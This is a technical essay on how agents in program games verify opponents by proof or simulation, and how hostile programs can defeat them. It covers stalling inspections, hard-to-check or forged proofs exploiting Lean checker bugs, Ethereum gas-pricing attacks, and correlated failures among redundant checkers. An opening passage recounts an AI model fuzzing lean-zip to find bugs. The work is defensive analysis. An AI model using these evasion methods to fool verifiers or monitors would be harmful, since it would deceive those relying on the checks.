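In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, had the AI model Claude attack lean-zip, a test he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He first removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not assume there was nothing to find. Claude ran 16 automated testers for about 19 hours and tried nearly 106 million inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found two faults that the proofs did not cover.

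The first flaw was in lean-zip's archive parser. An archive declares the compressed size of each file it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the figure against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive that declared several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made lean-zip run out of memory and stop. The ordinary unzip program checks the figure first. Nobody had proved anything about lean-zip's parser, and the theorem about compression covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed.

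The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs depend on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits into 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program can then write far past the end of that space and overwrite other data. Every version of Lean had this bug, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan published the result. For an agent that runs on Lean, this fault is potentially worse than the first, because corrupted memory can lead to a wrong verdict as well as a crash.

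A verified agent could have the same gap. A proof that its inspection always gives the correct answer does not establish how much time or memory the inspection needs, unless the theorem includes a bound on them.

### Proofs that are slow to check

Critch and colleagues assume that the time to check a proof is proportional to its length. This is reasonable if the proof spells out every step, because the checker only has to compare each line with the rules. A limit on length then also limits the time. But their theory requires a proof language with abbreviations. If the checker writes out abbreviations that contain other abbreviations, a short proof can expand until it uses up the checker's time or memory, as nested entities can in an XML parser.

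Proof assistants such as Lean also let a proof leave calculations to the checker, which shortens proofs but makes their checking time much harder to predict. The expression 2^(10¹²) is only a few characters long, but its value has a trillion binary digits, so a checker that calculated it in full would need 125 gigabytes to store it.

Testing whether two expressions are equal can take just as much computation. Let d₁ be the pair (0, 0), d₂ the pair (d₁, d₁), and so on up to d₄₀. Define e₁ to e₄₀ in the same way under different names. Written out in full, d₄₀ contains 2⁴⁰ zeros, or about 1.1 trillion, and a checker that expands both d₄₀ and e₄₀ has to compare them zero by zero. A checker that records that d₁ equals e₁, uses that to show that d₂ equals e₂, and so on, needs only about 40 comparisons. Lean's kernel records equalities to save time, and one of the soundness bugs repaired in August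 2026 was in how it did this. A checker's author may have to choose between a simple checker that is easy to stall and a faster one with more places where a bug could let a forged proof through.

An agent that builds its opponent's proof file instead of reading an exported proof is exposed to a cruder attack. The build runs the file's metaprograms, and one of them can loop forever.

### Proofs that are out of reach

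DupocBot's search is too slow to use even if the opponent does nothing to hinder it. With b symbols there are bᵏ texts of length k, and if b is large, the shorter texts add little to the total. If b is 100, there are 10²⁰ texts of ten characters, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all, so any practical version has to try promising proofs first.

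A cleverer search still has a limit, and a hostile author can write a program whose shortest proof exceeds it. For any program that halts, a step-by-step record of the run can serve as a proof of what it does, but if the run is long, a shorter proof may not exist. The author can therefore make the program's action depend on a long calculation whose result the author already knows.

Suppose the program scrambles a number a million times, then returns D if the result is even and C if it is odd. Its author has run it once and seen that the result is even. Running it takes a fraction of a second, but a proof that follows the calculation has many millions of characters, and for a good scrambling function nobody knows how to shorten it. The action has to depend on the result, because if the program returned D in both cases, a short proof could show that the loop ends without following the calculation.

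A CupodBot with a limit of a million characters would not find the proof that its opponent defects, so it would cooperate and get 0 points. DupocBot would find no proof of cooperation, so it would defect, leaving the hostile author with 1 point.

DupocBot would also defect against an honest program that performs a calculation like this before it cooperates. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage, arguing that it rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify and gives programmers a reason to avoid tangled code. This works only if programmers can simplify their code. A program that needs long calculations to do its job, or that contains a large neural network, may have no simpler version.

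### How long two simulators take

An agent that simulates its opponent can defeat the scrambling trick, but the opponent can still stall the simulation by looping, waiting, or simulating the agent in turn.

The average length of a chain of Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBots follows from a short calculation. Let E be the average number of simulations that result when one FairBot meets another. With probability 1 − ε, the first FairBot starts a simulation, and the simulated program then causes another E simulations on average. Therefore

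E = (1 − ε)(1 + E), which gives E = (1 − ε)/ε.

Counting the first program, a chain contains 1/ε programs on average, which is 10 for ε = 0.1 and 100 for ε = 0.01. Some chains are much longer. With ε = 0.1, about one in a hundred has at least 44 simulations. With ε = 0.001, 37% would reach 1,000 simulations, which exceeds Python's default recursion limit if they are all nested calls in one interpreter.

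A programmer choosing ε has to weigh the length of games between honest FairBots against the average loss of ε points to a program that always defects. Cutting that loss to a tenth makes those games ten times as long.

On his podcast AXRP, Filan called this repetition a little wasteful, since the time a proof-based agent needs does not depend on any ε. Oesterheld agreed. His compiler shortcut for two FairBots avoids the repetition and can also work for his more general programs, which may respond to a simulated action with a different one. For those, the compiler would draw the chain's length at random, with the same probabilities as in a real chain, and work out the result from there.

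### Several opponents at once

In a game with more than two players, an agent may simulate all n of its opponents. Each program then starts n simulations with probability 1 − ε, or n(1 − ε) on average. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* explains that the simulations multiply instead of dying out when this average is greater than 1. With two opponents and ε = 0.1, the agent starts 1.8 simulations on average, these start 3.24 more, and at the tenth level there are about 357.

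To keep the number below 1, ε must exceed 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two opponents and 2/3 for three. An agent with an ε this large would cooperate blindly in most games.

The process can still end by luck if the first few programs happen to cooperate without simulating anyone. Let h be the probability that a program with two opponents finishes. It finishes if it skips the simulations, or if it starts both and both finish:

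h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

This equation has the solutions h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues prove that the probability can't exceed the second solution when ε is below 1/2. The table shows what this bound implies for different values of ε. Its middle columns refer to the two-player game.

| ε | Average number of programs run | Average loss to a constant defector | Chance of finishing with two opponents |
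|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |

The same explosion can occur with a single opponent that runs the agent twice before it answers. Each time the agent simulates this opponent, two more copies of the agent start, so the equation for h is the same and the agent finishes only one time in nine when ε is 0.1. The opponent's code contains no endless loop, and running another program twice is a reasonable way to test for random behaviour. But the opponent would also hang in the real game, so an attacker would have to add a timer or some other way to stop the simulations.

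### Published repairs

In the simplest repair that Cooper and colleagues describe, each program simulates only one of its opponents. It can choose the opponent at random, or the programs can follow a fixed circle in which the first simulates the second, the second the third, and the third the first. Either way, the average number of new simulations falls back to 1 − ε.

This is enough in their three-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where anyone who sees a defection can punish everybody by defecting too. With random choice, cooperation is stable there as long as ε is at most 1/3. It is not enough in a game where the punishment has to hit the right player, because an agent that sees one opponent defect in a simulation cannot tell whether that opponent defected first or was punishing somebody else.

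Another repair is to make all the programs stop at the same depth. In Cooper and colleagues' design, the random sequence that each program receives sets this depth. If T numbers in the sequence come before the first one below ε, no chain of simulations can be longer than T. Programs that share one random sequence and use the same ε get the same T.

Every program of this kind finishes with probability 1, but it may take far too long because it simulates all the players, including itself, at every earlier step. With three players, a depth of T leads to 4ᵀ program runs, including the first. When ε is 0.1, T is 9 on average, and a depth of 9 leads to 262,144 runs.

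Nearly all of these runs are duplicates. Each earlier step has only three different simulations, one for each player, so nine steps require 27. A program that stores each result can look it up instead of running the same simulation again. Cooper and colleagues prove that the average running time is infinite for small ε if the programs store nothing. With storage, it is finite and grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε, provided the players' strategies are quick to compute.

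As Cooper and colleagues summarise, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) had made programs stop together by a different method. The programs consult a shared random device that has access to the depth of each simulation. The device gives the same signal to all programs at the same depth, so they all stop there.

None of this protects an agent from an opponent that ignores the design. Cooper and colleagues' proof still holds if one player submits a different kind of program, but only under certain conditions, including that the program starts a finite number of simulations and halts whenever they halt. A hostile program can break these conditions with a single infinite loop.

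The opponent could also make stored results useless by changing the input slightly in each call, so that no two calls match. The store also needs to be protected from writes by the opponent's code. Otherwise, the opponent could enter C as the result of its own simulation and then defect.

### Who gains from stalling

Whether an attacker profits depends mainly on what the agent does when it has no verdict. The attacker in this table stalls the inspection and defects. It would have earned 1 point by defecting openly against an agent that recognised the defection, and 2 points by cooperating honestly.

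| Agent's response to an unfinished inspection | Attacker's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Gives no answer (2013 rules) | 1 | 0 |

A reliable method of stalling helps an attacker as much as a forged proof does when the target agent cooperates by default. If the agent defects by default, stalling gains the attacker nothing, and the attacker loses a point if the agent would otherwise have recognised it as a cooperator. Under the 2013 rules, stalling helps only an attacker competing for rank. The advantage is largest in a contest between two programs, where a score of 1–0 wins but 1–1 does not.

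The payoffs above leave out the cost of computing. If the agent pays for machine time, an opponent can make it pay for the longest inspection it allows, even though both programs then defect and get 1 point each. The opponent has a reason to do this only if it benefits from the agent's expenses, as a business competitor might. It may spend very little itself, because colliding names found in one search can be used against every agent that has the same hash function and no secret key.

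Stalling can also harm honest programs that have nothing to do with the attack. Suppose that 60% of an agent's opponents are cooperators, and that the agent gains a point from each one it recognises, compared with defecting against everyone. Another 20% defect openly, and the last 20% stall. An ordinary inspection costs 0.01 points and a stalled one costs m. The average gain from inspecting is then

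0.6 − 0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2m = 0.592 − 0.2m.

If m is greater than 2.96, the agent does better to stop inspecting and defect against everyone. Each honest cooperator that foresees this then gets 1 instead of 2.

A simulator can also reduce the computation it uses by raising ε. Suppose half of its opponents always defect, the other half are FairBots with the same ε, and each program run deducts c points from its score. The simulator then loses about ε/2 points per game to defectors and about c/(2ε) points per game to program runs against FairBots. The total loss is smallest when ε = √c, so if each run deducts 0.0001 points, the best ε is about 0.01.

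Critch and colleagues raise a similar question about PrudentBot, a proof-based agent that resembles DupocBot but makes a second search for a proof, which allows it to defect against programs that always cooperate. It then gets 3 points instead of 2 from each such program. If one in ten of the cooperators it recognises always cooperates, the second search is worthwhile only if it takes less than a tenth of a point off PrudentBot's score. It is an open question whether PrudentBot can work at all with a limit on proof length, and Critch and colleagues suggest studying how a population of such agents would develop if searching reduced their payoffs.

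## Limits on inspection and the choice when they are reached

An agent's public code includes its limit on inspection and the action it takes when it reaches that limit, so an opponent's author can plan for both.

### Clocks and counters

An agent can limit either the time an inspection takes or the amount of computation it does. To limit the time, it runs the inspection in a separate process and stops that process when a clock reaches the limit. To limit the computation, it runs the opponent in an interpreter that charges for every instruction from a fixed step budget:

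```
run_with_budget(program, input, budget):
    while program has not finished:
        price = price_of(next instruction)
        if price > budget:
            return NO_VERDICT
        budget = budget - price
        execute(next instruction)
    return the program's answer
```

Whether an inspection finishes within a time limit depends on the computer. Perez and Livshits (2020), in *Broken Metre*, timed a set of deliberately slow programs on two machines with the same software. The programs took 47 seconds on a rented server and 18 seconds on a faster machine, so an agent with a 30-second limit would reach a verdict only on the faster machine. In another test, more than half of the programs ran 27 to 29 times faster when the operating system still had the data they needed in memory. An opponent running on the same machine at the same time can also push the inspection past its limit by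 keeping the processor busy.

When an agent limits its inspection by counting steps, the same program and input give the same result on every machine, so other agents can reason about it from its source code. The Lean code of Duclaux and colleagues runs each program with a fixed amount of "fuel", and once a program has reached an answer, more fuel never changes it. BudgetBot's limit is one second of clock time, so nobody can tell from its source alone what it will do in a close case.

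A resource limit has to weight instructions by how much work they do rather than only count them, because a single instruction can do almost any amount of work. In Python, one multiplication can involve two numbers with a billion digits each.

### Limits before parsing

The counter starts only when the interpreter runs the program. By then a parser has read the whole text, and a hostile text may already have used up the agent's memory. The agent therefore needs some limits that apply earlier:

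- It counts characters as they arrive and stops reading at a maximum. It should not rely on a length that the opponent declares, which was lean-zip's mistake.
- It scans the text with a single counter that goes up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one, and stops if the counter gets too high. Many parsers call themselves again for each open bracket, so 100,000 of them could exhaust the parser's memory, but the scan has to store only one number.
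- If the language has macros, it counts the expanded characters as it produces them.

The bracket scan wrongly counts brackets inside comments and quotations, and it misses nesting that uses no brackets, such as a long row of minus signs. The parser should therefore also track nesting depth itself.

### Ethereum's price list

Ethereum shows how hard it is to set prices for hostile code. The computers in its network all run the same programs, called smart contracts, and must agree on every result, so they cannot use a clock to decide when to stop a program. Each instruction uses a certain amount of "gas", and a program stops when its gas runs out.

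A program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the result uses 20,014 gas under the prices that Perez and Livshits describe. It uses 9 to load three numbers, 5 to multiply, and 20,000 to store the result permanently. The sender also pays a base charge of 21,000 gas. A program also uses gas for every unit of memory up to the highest address it accesses, so one that tries to read address 2¹⁰⁰ runs out of gas at once.

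According to *Gas cost increases for state access opcodes*, a proposal for new prices, the main purpose of gas is to estimate how long each instruction takes. In September 2016 attackers exploited a bad estimate by flooding the network with transactions that repeated EXTCODESIZE, an instruction that looks up the size of another program's code. It cost only 20 gas, although it made the computer search its disk. These transactions took 20 to 80 seconds when Perez and Livshits replayed them, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. Soon afterwards, attackers used a free instruction for deleting programs to create large numbers of new accounts, which filled the computers' memory. Ethereum's developers raised the price of EXTCODESIZE to 700 gas and that of the deletion instruction to 5,000.

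Perez and Livshits looked systematically for the remaining errors, first by replaying two and a half months of transactions. They found that even the prices for arithmetic did not match running times. Division cost the same as multiplication but took about five times as long. They then used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random programs and repeatedly recombines and alters them, to find programs that run slowly for their price.

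An average transaction on the test machine used 20 million gas per second. The first generation of attack programs used 1.25 million, and generation 243 used only 107,000. A full block (a batch of transactions) of these programs took 93 seconds to run, while the network produced a new block about every 13 seconds. The attack would have cost about six US cents per second of delay. In a program game it might be free, because an opponent is not usually charged for the computation used to inspect it.

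### Repricing

*Dodging a bullet* (Swende and Szilagyi, 2021) reports that Ethereum's developers responded by raising the gas charged for several operations in December 2019. Even so, a simple loop that looked up random accounts at 700 gas each could still take 38 to 50 seconds to use 10 million gas.

The developers then considered a penalty for each lookup that failed to find an account. Szilagyi found a way around it. The computer has to do the lookup before it knows whether the penalty applies, and by then the program may have too little gas left to cover the penalty. An attacker can put the lookup in an inner call that runs out of gas, and the outer program can carry on and make another such call. A step counter should therefore charge for work before the work is done, as the routine above does.

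In April 2021 the developers instead raised the price of the first access to each item in a transaction and kept later accesses cheap. *EIP-2929* gives the new prices. For two of the instructions, the price in gas changed as follows:

| What the instruction looks up | Before October 2016 | From October 2016 | From December 2019 | First access from April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of another program's code | 20 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 |
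| An account's balance | 20 | 400 | 700 | 2,600 |

In a test by Swende and Szilagyi, this reduced the time to run 25 million gas of attack code from 14.3 seconds to about 3.1. A faster way of storing accounts then reduced it to about 0.3 seconds.

The next change to these prices is part of an upgrade called Glamsterdam, due on a test network on 15 December 2026 (Chowdhary, 2026, *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*). A preliminary list from Ethereum Improvement Proposals raises the surcharge for first writing to a storage location from 2,800 to 10,000 gas. It leaves the prices of computing instructions unchanged, because software that runs transactions in parallel has made those instructions fast enough.

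Repricing operations can also break honest programs. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) reports that most past transactions would still work, but that a small number of programs would fail because they contain fixed gas amounts. A simulator with a fixed step budget has the same weakness. If its interpreter starts counting more steps for the same operations, the simulator may stop recognising a cooperator, even though neither program has changed.

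A single price list may not suit every resource. In *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, Heimbach and Babel (2026) found that writing to storage used 34.9% of the gas spent on running programs on Ethereum. On Base, a related network, the largest shares they report were for storage reads and computation. Ethereum's mix of resource use also shifted during 2025. They take these differences as evidence for metering each resource separately. The survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends treating prices as measurements that need regular updates.

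A simulator's task is easier than Ethereum's because it can leave out the instructions that caused most of the trouble. The slow programs spent most of their time on disk access, which a program that chooses C or D rarely needs. The remaining pricing errors are more like those in Ethereum's arithmetic. At the speeds Perez and Livshits measured, a budget of 105 million gas lasts 10 seconds for a program that only divides, 2 seconds for one that only multiplies and 0.6 seconds for one that only raises numbers to powers. An agent with ten seconds available should set its budget for the slowest case, which here is division. It can also use a clock in case the prices are wrong, but should set the time limit well above ten seconds so that the clock almost never decides the outcome.

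### Cooperating or defecting by default

An agent that reaches its inspection limit has to choose an action without a result from the inspection. Suppose a share h of the opponents that make it reach the limit are slow but honest programs that predict the agent's default action and match it, while the rest stall on purpose and defect.

| Default action | Agent's payoff against a slow honest program | Agent's payoff against a staller | Average |
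|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2h |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperating by default is better if h is more than 1/2. But h will change once authors know the default, because cooperating by default rewards stalling. Defecting by default removes that reward but wrongly rejects every slow honest program.

Neither default can make slow programs cooperate in equilibrium. When the agent reaches its limit, it takes the same action whatever the slow program would have done. The slow program's author can therefore gain a point by making it defect, which raises the score from 2 to 3 if the agent cooperates and from 0 to 1 if the agent defects.

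### Randomising and retrying

The agent could cooperate with probability p when it reaches the limit. A program that stalls on purpose and then defects does no better than an honest cooperator if p is at most 1/2, the same upper bound as for ε in the ε-grounded FairBot. A slow program that cooperates gets 2p points on average, which is at least the 1 point from mutual defection if p is at least 1/2. Only p = 1/2 meets both conditions, and the slow program then gets no more from cooperating than it would from mutual defection.

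Other payoffs allow a wider range for p, such as 1/3 to 2/3 in a game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. With p = 1/2, the agent gets 3.5 on average from a slow cooperator and 0.5 from a staller, compared with 1 from either when both the agent and its opponent defect. It gains 2.5 points from each slow cooperator and loses half a point to each staller, so randomising is worthwhile if there are fewer than five stallers for each slow cooperator. The slow program's author would still do better by making it defect.

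A second inspection with a larger budget avoids this problem because it can tell the two apart. It is most useful to an agent with several opponents. Suppose such an agent has 10 million steps to inspect 20 opponents. Fifteen need 10,000 steps each, three need a million each, and two never finish.

- If the agent gives each opponent 500,000 steps, it recognises the fifteen fast ones and misses the three slow ones.
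- If it first gives each opponent 10,000 steps, it recognises the fifteen fast ones and has 9.8 million steps left. It can then continue the five unfinished inspections with 1.96 million steps each, which is enough for the three slow ones.

The second method would still work if six of the opponents stalled, but not if seven did. It also makes the agent harder to predict, because its verdict on one opponent depends on how long the others take.

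The agent can also save computation by running the second inspection only with probability r and defecting whenever it has no verdict. A slow cooperator then gets 2r points on average, so r must be at least 1/2 for cooperating to be no worse than mutual defection. A defector never gets 3 points, as it sometimes would if the agent cooperated at random.

### How large the limit has to be

Löb's theorem, which explains why two DupocBots cooperate, puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch (2016) proved a version with a limit in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Let p(k) be the statement "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy". DupocBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's theorem implies that p(k) then has a proof for every k above some threshold.

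The argument uses a statement about its own proof:

1. Logicians can construct a statement S(k) that is equivalent to "if S(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true". "Short" here means a length that grows faster than the number of digits in k, but much more slowly than k itself.
2. Suppose S(k) has a short proof. The proof system can then also prove that this short proof exists. Together the two proofs yield a proof of p(k), which fits into k characters if k is large.
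3. DupocBot finds that proof and cooperates, so p(k) is true. This establishes "if S(k) has a short proof, then p(k) is true", which is S(k) itself.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are one general proof of S(k) for all large k. To apply it to a particular k, one only has to write out that number, so the proof for each large k is short. By step 3, p(k) is true.

The general proof has a fixed length, and the limit k only has to be large enough to fit it. Suppose the proof took 10,000 characters and each digit of k added 100. A five-digit k would then have to be at least 10,500. Critch does not calculate the real threshold, so an agent's author would have to find a workable limit by experiment.

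Critch also shows that two different agents with different limits cooperate if both limits are large enough. To cooperate, each agent has to search further when its opponent's source is longer, because its proofs must refer to numbers in that source, such as the opponent's own limit. If checking takes time proportional to a proof's length, an extra allowance of seven times the square of the source length meets Critch's condition, which is 7 million characters for a source of 1,000 and 28 million for a source of 2,000. A hostile author could therefore increase the agent's work by padding the source with comments, so the agent has to cap the source's length first.

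A practical search that stops after a certain number of steps may miss a proof within the length limit. The theorem then no longer applies, and two copies of the agent may both defect.

The same theorem provides another argument against cooperating by default. Critch and colleagues show that two copies of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, both defect when their limit is large, because each finds a proof that the other will defect. With a very small limit, neither finds a proof and both cooperate, so a larger limit makes them less cooperative with each other.

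Cooperation that results from a failed search is also hard for others to verify. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Finding a proof would make the proved statement false, so in a sound system the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement that it defects is then true but has no proof of at most k characters. Proving that a search fails can therefore take a longer proof than any the search covers. DupocBot avoids this difficulty when it cooperates, because its cooperation follows from a proof that exists.

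### When computation lowers the payoff

Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009) lets players write their programs in a general-purpose language and reduces their payoffs as computation time grows. As Critch notes, cooperation in Fortnow's examples depends on testing whether programs are equal, which is as fragile as CliqueBot's text match. But the discount can apply to any recognition routine.

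In a simple version of the idea, each step of inspection reduces the agent's payoff by a millionth. If the agent defects immediately, it gets 1 point from an opponent that foresees this. If it inspects a cooperator for t steps first, it gets 2 × 0.999999ᵗ. Inspecting is better if it takes fewer than about 693,000 steps. If only half of the opponents are cooperators, the maximum falls to about 405,000.

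Critch's theorem gives a minimum for the limit on proof length, and discounting gives a maximum for the time spent searching for a proof. An exhaustive search cannot satisfy both. If there are 100 symbols and trying each text takes one step, the search would pass the maximum before trying every three-character text.

If the discount depends on the time until both programs have answered, a staller loses the same proportion of its payoff as the agent. But if each player's payoff is discounted only for its own steps, a staller with a short program loses almost nothing.

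The maximum also depends on the payoff for mutual defection, which is 0 in the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues. Cooperation is then better than mutual defection however much the discount reduces its payoff, so the rule sets no maximum. To set one, an agent's author would have to subtract a fixed amount per step instead of a percentage.

### Proofs from the opponent

The agent can avoid the search by requiring each opponent to supply a proof that it cooperates. If checking takes ten steps per character, a 10,500-character proof takes 105,000 steps. With the discount above, those steps reduce the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 1.8, still well above 1.

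The format should also keep the checker from having to search. In the format Critch considers, each line of a proof states which earlier lines it follows from.

Requiring the opponent's author to supply a proof shifts most of the work to the person who knows best why the program cooperates. It also makes defecting by default less harmful. If the checker has a step budget, honest authors can run it themselves and know in advance whether the agent will accept their proof. If a proof is too long, they can shorten it or simplify the program. With a time limit, a proof that passes on the author's machine might still fail on the agent's.

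An author may need a new proof for each version of the agent, since the proof is about what the program does when it receives that version's source.

The larger drawback is that the checker is vulnerable to forged proofs and to proofs that take far longer to check than their length suggests. A limit on the number of steps stops the slow proofs but not the forged ones, which can be short and quick to check.

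The checker's author can reduce both risks by choosing a simpler logic, but legitimate proofs then need a higher resource limit. If the logic allows abbreviations, as Critch's theorem requires, the checker should count the full length of each abbreviation's expansion against the limit before expanding it.

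## Redundant checkers and agents with several recognition routines

An agent that accepts proofs from its opponents can run each proof through two checkers and cooperate only if both accept it. This makes forgery harder but loses some honest partners. An agent can also carry several recognition routines, such as a text match, a proof checker and a simulator, and cooperate if any one of them accepts the opponent. It then finds more partners, but an attacker only has to fool one routine.

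### All must accept, or any may

Let a₁ be the probability that the first check falsely accepts an attacker, r₁ the probability that it falsely rejects a cooperator, and a₂ and r₂ the same for the second check. If the errors are independent, the combined rates are:

| | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| **Both must accept** | a₁a₂ | r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂ |
| **Either may accept** | a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂ | r₁r₂ |

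If two checkers each have an independent 1% chance of accepting a forgery, the chance that both accept it is 0.01%. If an agent has three alternative routines, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw, an attacker fails only if none of the three has a flaw. The probability of that is 0.99³, or 97.03%, so the attacker has a 2.97% chance of success. A majority vote among three independent checkers has an error rate between these two. If each checker errs with probability a, the vote errs with probability 3a² − 2a³, which is about 0.03% when a is 1%.

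Adding a second check can increase the total number of errors. Daugman's *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives the formulas above for identity tests such as fingerprints and voices. In his example, a strong test wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 impostors and wrongly rejects 1 in 1,000 genuine users, while for a weak test both rates are 1 in 100. With 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the strong test alone makes 200 errors. The two tests combined make 1,100, nearly all of them false rejections if users must pass both tests, or false acceptances if passing either one is enough.

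These totals apply directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because the agent loses 1 point for a false acceptance and 1 point for a false rejection of a partner that foresees it. Daugman's remedy is to adjust the weaker test. If both tests must accept, the weaker test's false rejection rate has to be less than twice the stronger test's error rate.

Real proof checkers reject some valid proofs. An agent that required both Lean's official kernel and lean4lean to accept would reject seven of the 150 valid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, a newer checker written from scratch, reached no verdict on three valid proofs. One of the three, about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, is also among lean4lean's seven, so requiring all three checkers to accept would exclude at most nine. Many of the arena's tests are deliberately awkward, so the checkers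 should accept a larger share of ordinary proofs.

PrudentBot also cooperates only if two checks succeed, though they test different things. In Oesterheld's version, it has to prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1 and θ is 0.95, the second proof does not exist, so PrudentBot defects and the FairBot cooperates one time in ten. PrudentBot then gets 1.2 points on average and the FairBot gets 0.9, although both would get 2 if θ were 0.85.

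### Programs that fail together

If separately written checkers failed independently, an agent's author could make false acceptance as rare as they liked by adding more checkers. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a 1984 experiment, published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In it, 27 students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

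Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed on each of 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the versions had failed independently.

Version 7 failed on 71 inputs. Versions 12 and 14, both from the other university, failed on all 71, so running either of them alongside version 7 would have caught none of its mistakes. Version 12 failed 427 times in all. If its failures had been independent of version 7's, the expected number of shared failures would have been 71 × 427 / 1,000,000 = 0.03.

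Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. To test whether three points lie on a line, more than one student checked whether the angle was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave similar answers.

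In this experiment, two versions could fail on the same input but produce different wrong outputs, which a comparison would reveal. A proof checker has only two possible verdicts, so two checkers that are both wrong about a proof always agree.

Some proponents of multi-version programming disputed the experiment, as Knight and Leveson recount in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper covered only one problem, and they did not conclude that using several versions is pointless.

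Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment using AI coding agents as the programmers. They obtained 48 working versions from five coding tools, in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Many versions made the same mistake when finding the smallest circle that contains three points. They computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using different languages did not remove the overlap. There were 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

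Majority voting still reduced the average number of failing inputs, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the groups never failed. The published figures imply that the other 32% failed on about 416 inputs each, close to the maximum of 419, because voting removed the individual mistakes but not the shared one. Voting therefore helps less against an attacker, who needs only one bad input and can find one for 32% of the groups, compared with 44% of the single versions.

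Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, express the overlap as an extra term. The probability that two defences both miss an attack is a₁a₂ plus the covariance of their weaknesses, which is positive if the attacks that one tends to miss are also those that the other tends to miss. For two checkers that each accept 1% of forgeries, the joint rate can be anything from 0 to 1%:

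- If no forgery fools both, it is 0.
- If the overlap is what chance would produce, it is 0.01%.
- If the same forgeries fool both, it is 1%, and the second checker adds nothing.

The second checker's own error rate is therefore a poor guide to its value. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each defence separately against each type of attack and choosing defences with complementary weaknesses. lean4lean is a poor complement to Lean's official kernel because much of it is a translation of that kernel and, according to Lean's arena page on the checker, it is "not really an independent implementation". Even so, it probably caught one of the August 2026 forgeries that nanoda missed, so checkers that share a design do not always fail together.

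### When the attacker looks for the overlap

A checker that makes no random choices always gives the same verdict on the same proof. The 1% in the examples above therefore describes the defender's uncertainty about whether an attacker has a working forgery. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this use of probability is justified because a defender cannot know what an attacker will find.

But the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of fooling a checker, 69 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. If each attempt had a 0.01% chance of fooling two checkers at once, it would take about 6,900. A program can make that many attempts in private before the match.

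The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture needed one bug in Lean's kernel and another in the checker nanoda. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* treats this need for two bugs as support for independent checking. But Lean (2026) warns in the release note for the repair that one proof can exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in the other checker.

Both statements are true, but two bugs do not always combine. Each checker has to accept the whole of the same fixed proof, so a step that exploits a bug in one checker must also get past the other. In the Collatz file, a single expression exploited both bugs. The kernel skipped it, and nanoda wrongly accepted it. If nanoda's bug had been in an unrelated part of its code, nanoda would have rejected that expression and the forgery would have failed.

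This protection depends on both checkers reading the same proof. If their parsers differ, an attacker may be able to write one file that each checker reads as a different forged proof, one that exploits that checker's bug. The attacker then no longer needs a single proof that exploits both bugs.

Testing cannot establish that two very reliable checkers fail independently. Butler and Finelli make this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. It would take about three million random tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that two checkers fail together on fewer than one input in a million. Even then, the tests would provide little evidence about deliberately constructed inputs.

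How much the overlap matters also depends on the attacker's skill. According to *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), assuming that flaws are independent overstates the effort an attacker needs to defeat diverse software, especially if the software is of low quality. If the attacker can exploit any flaw, the correlation between flaws doesn't affect the network's security.

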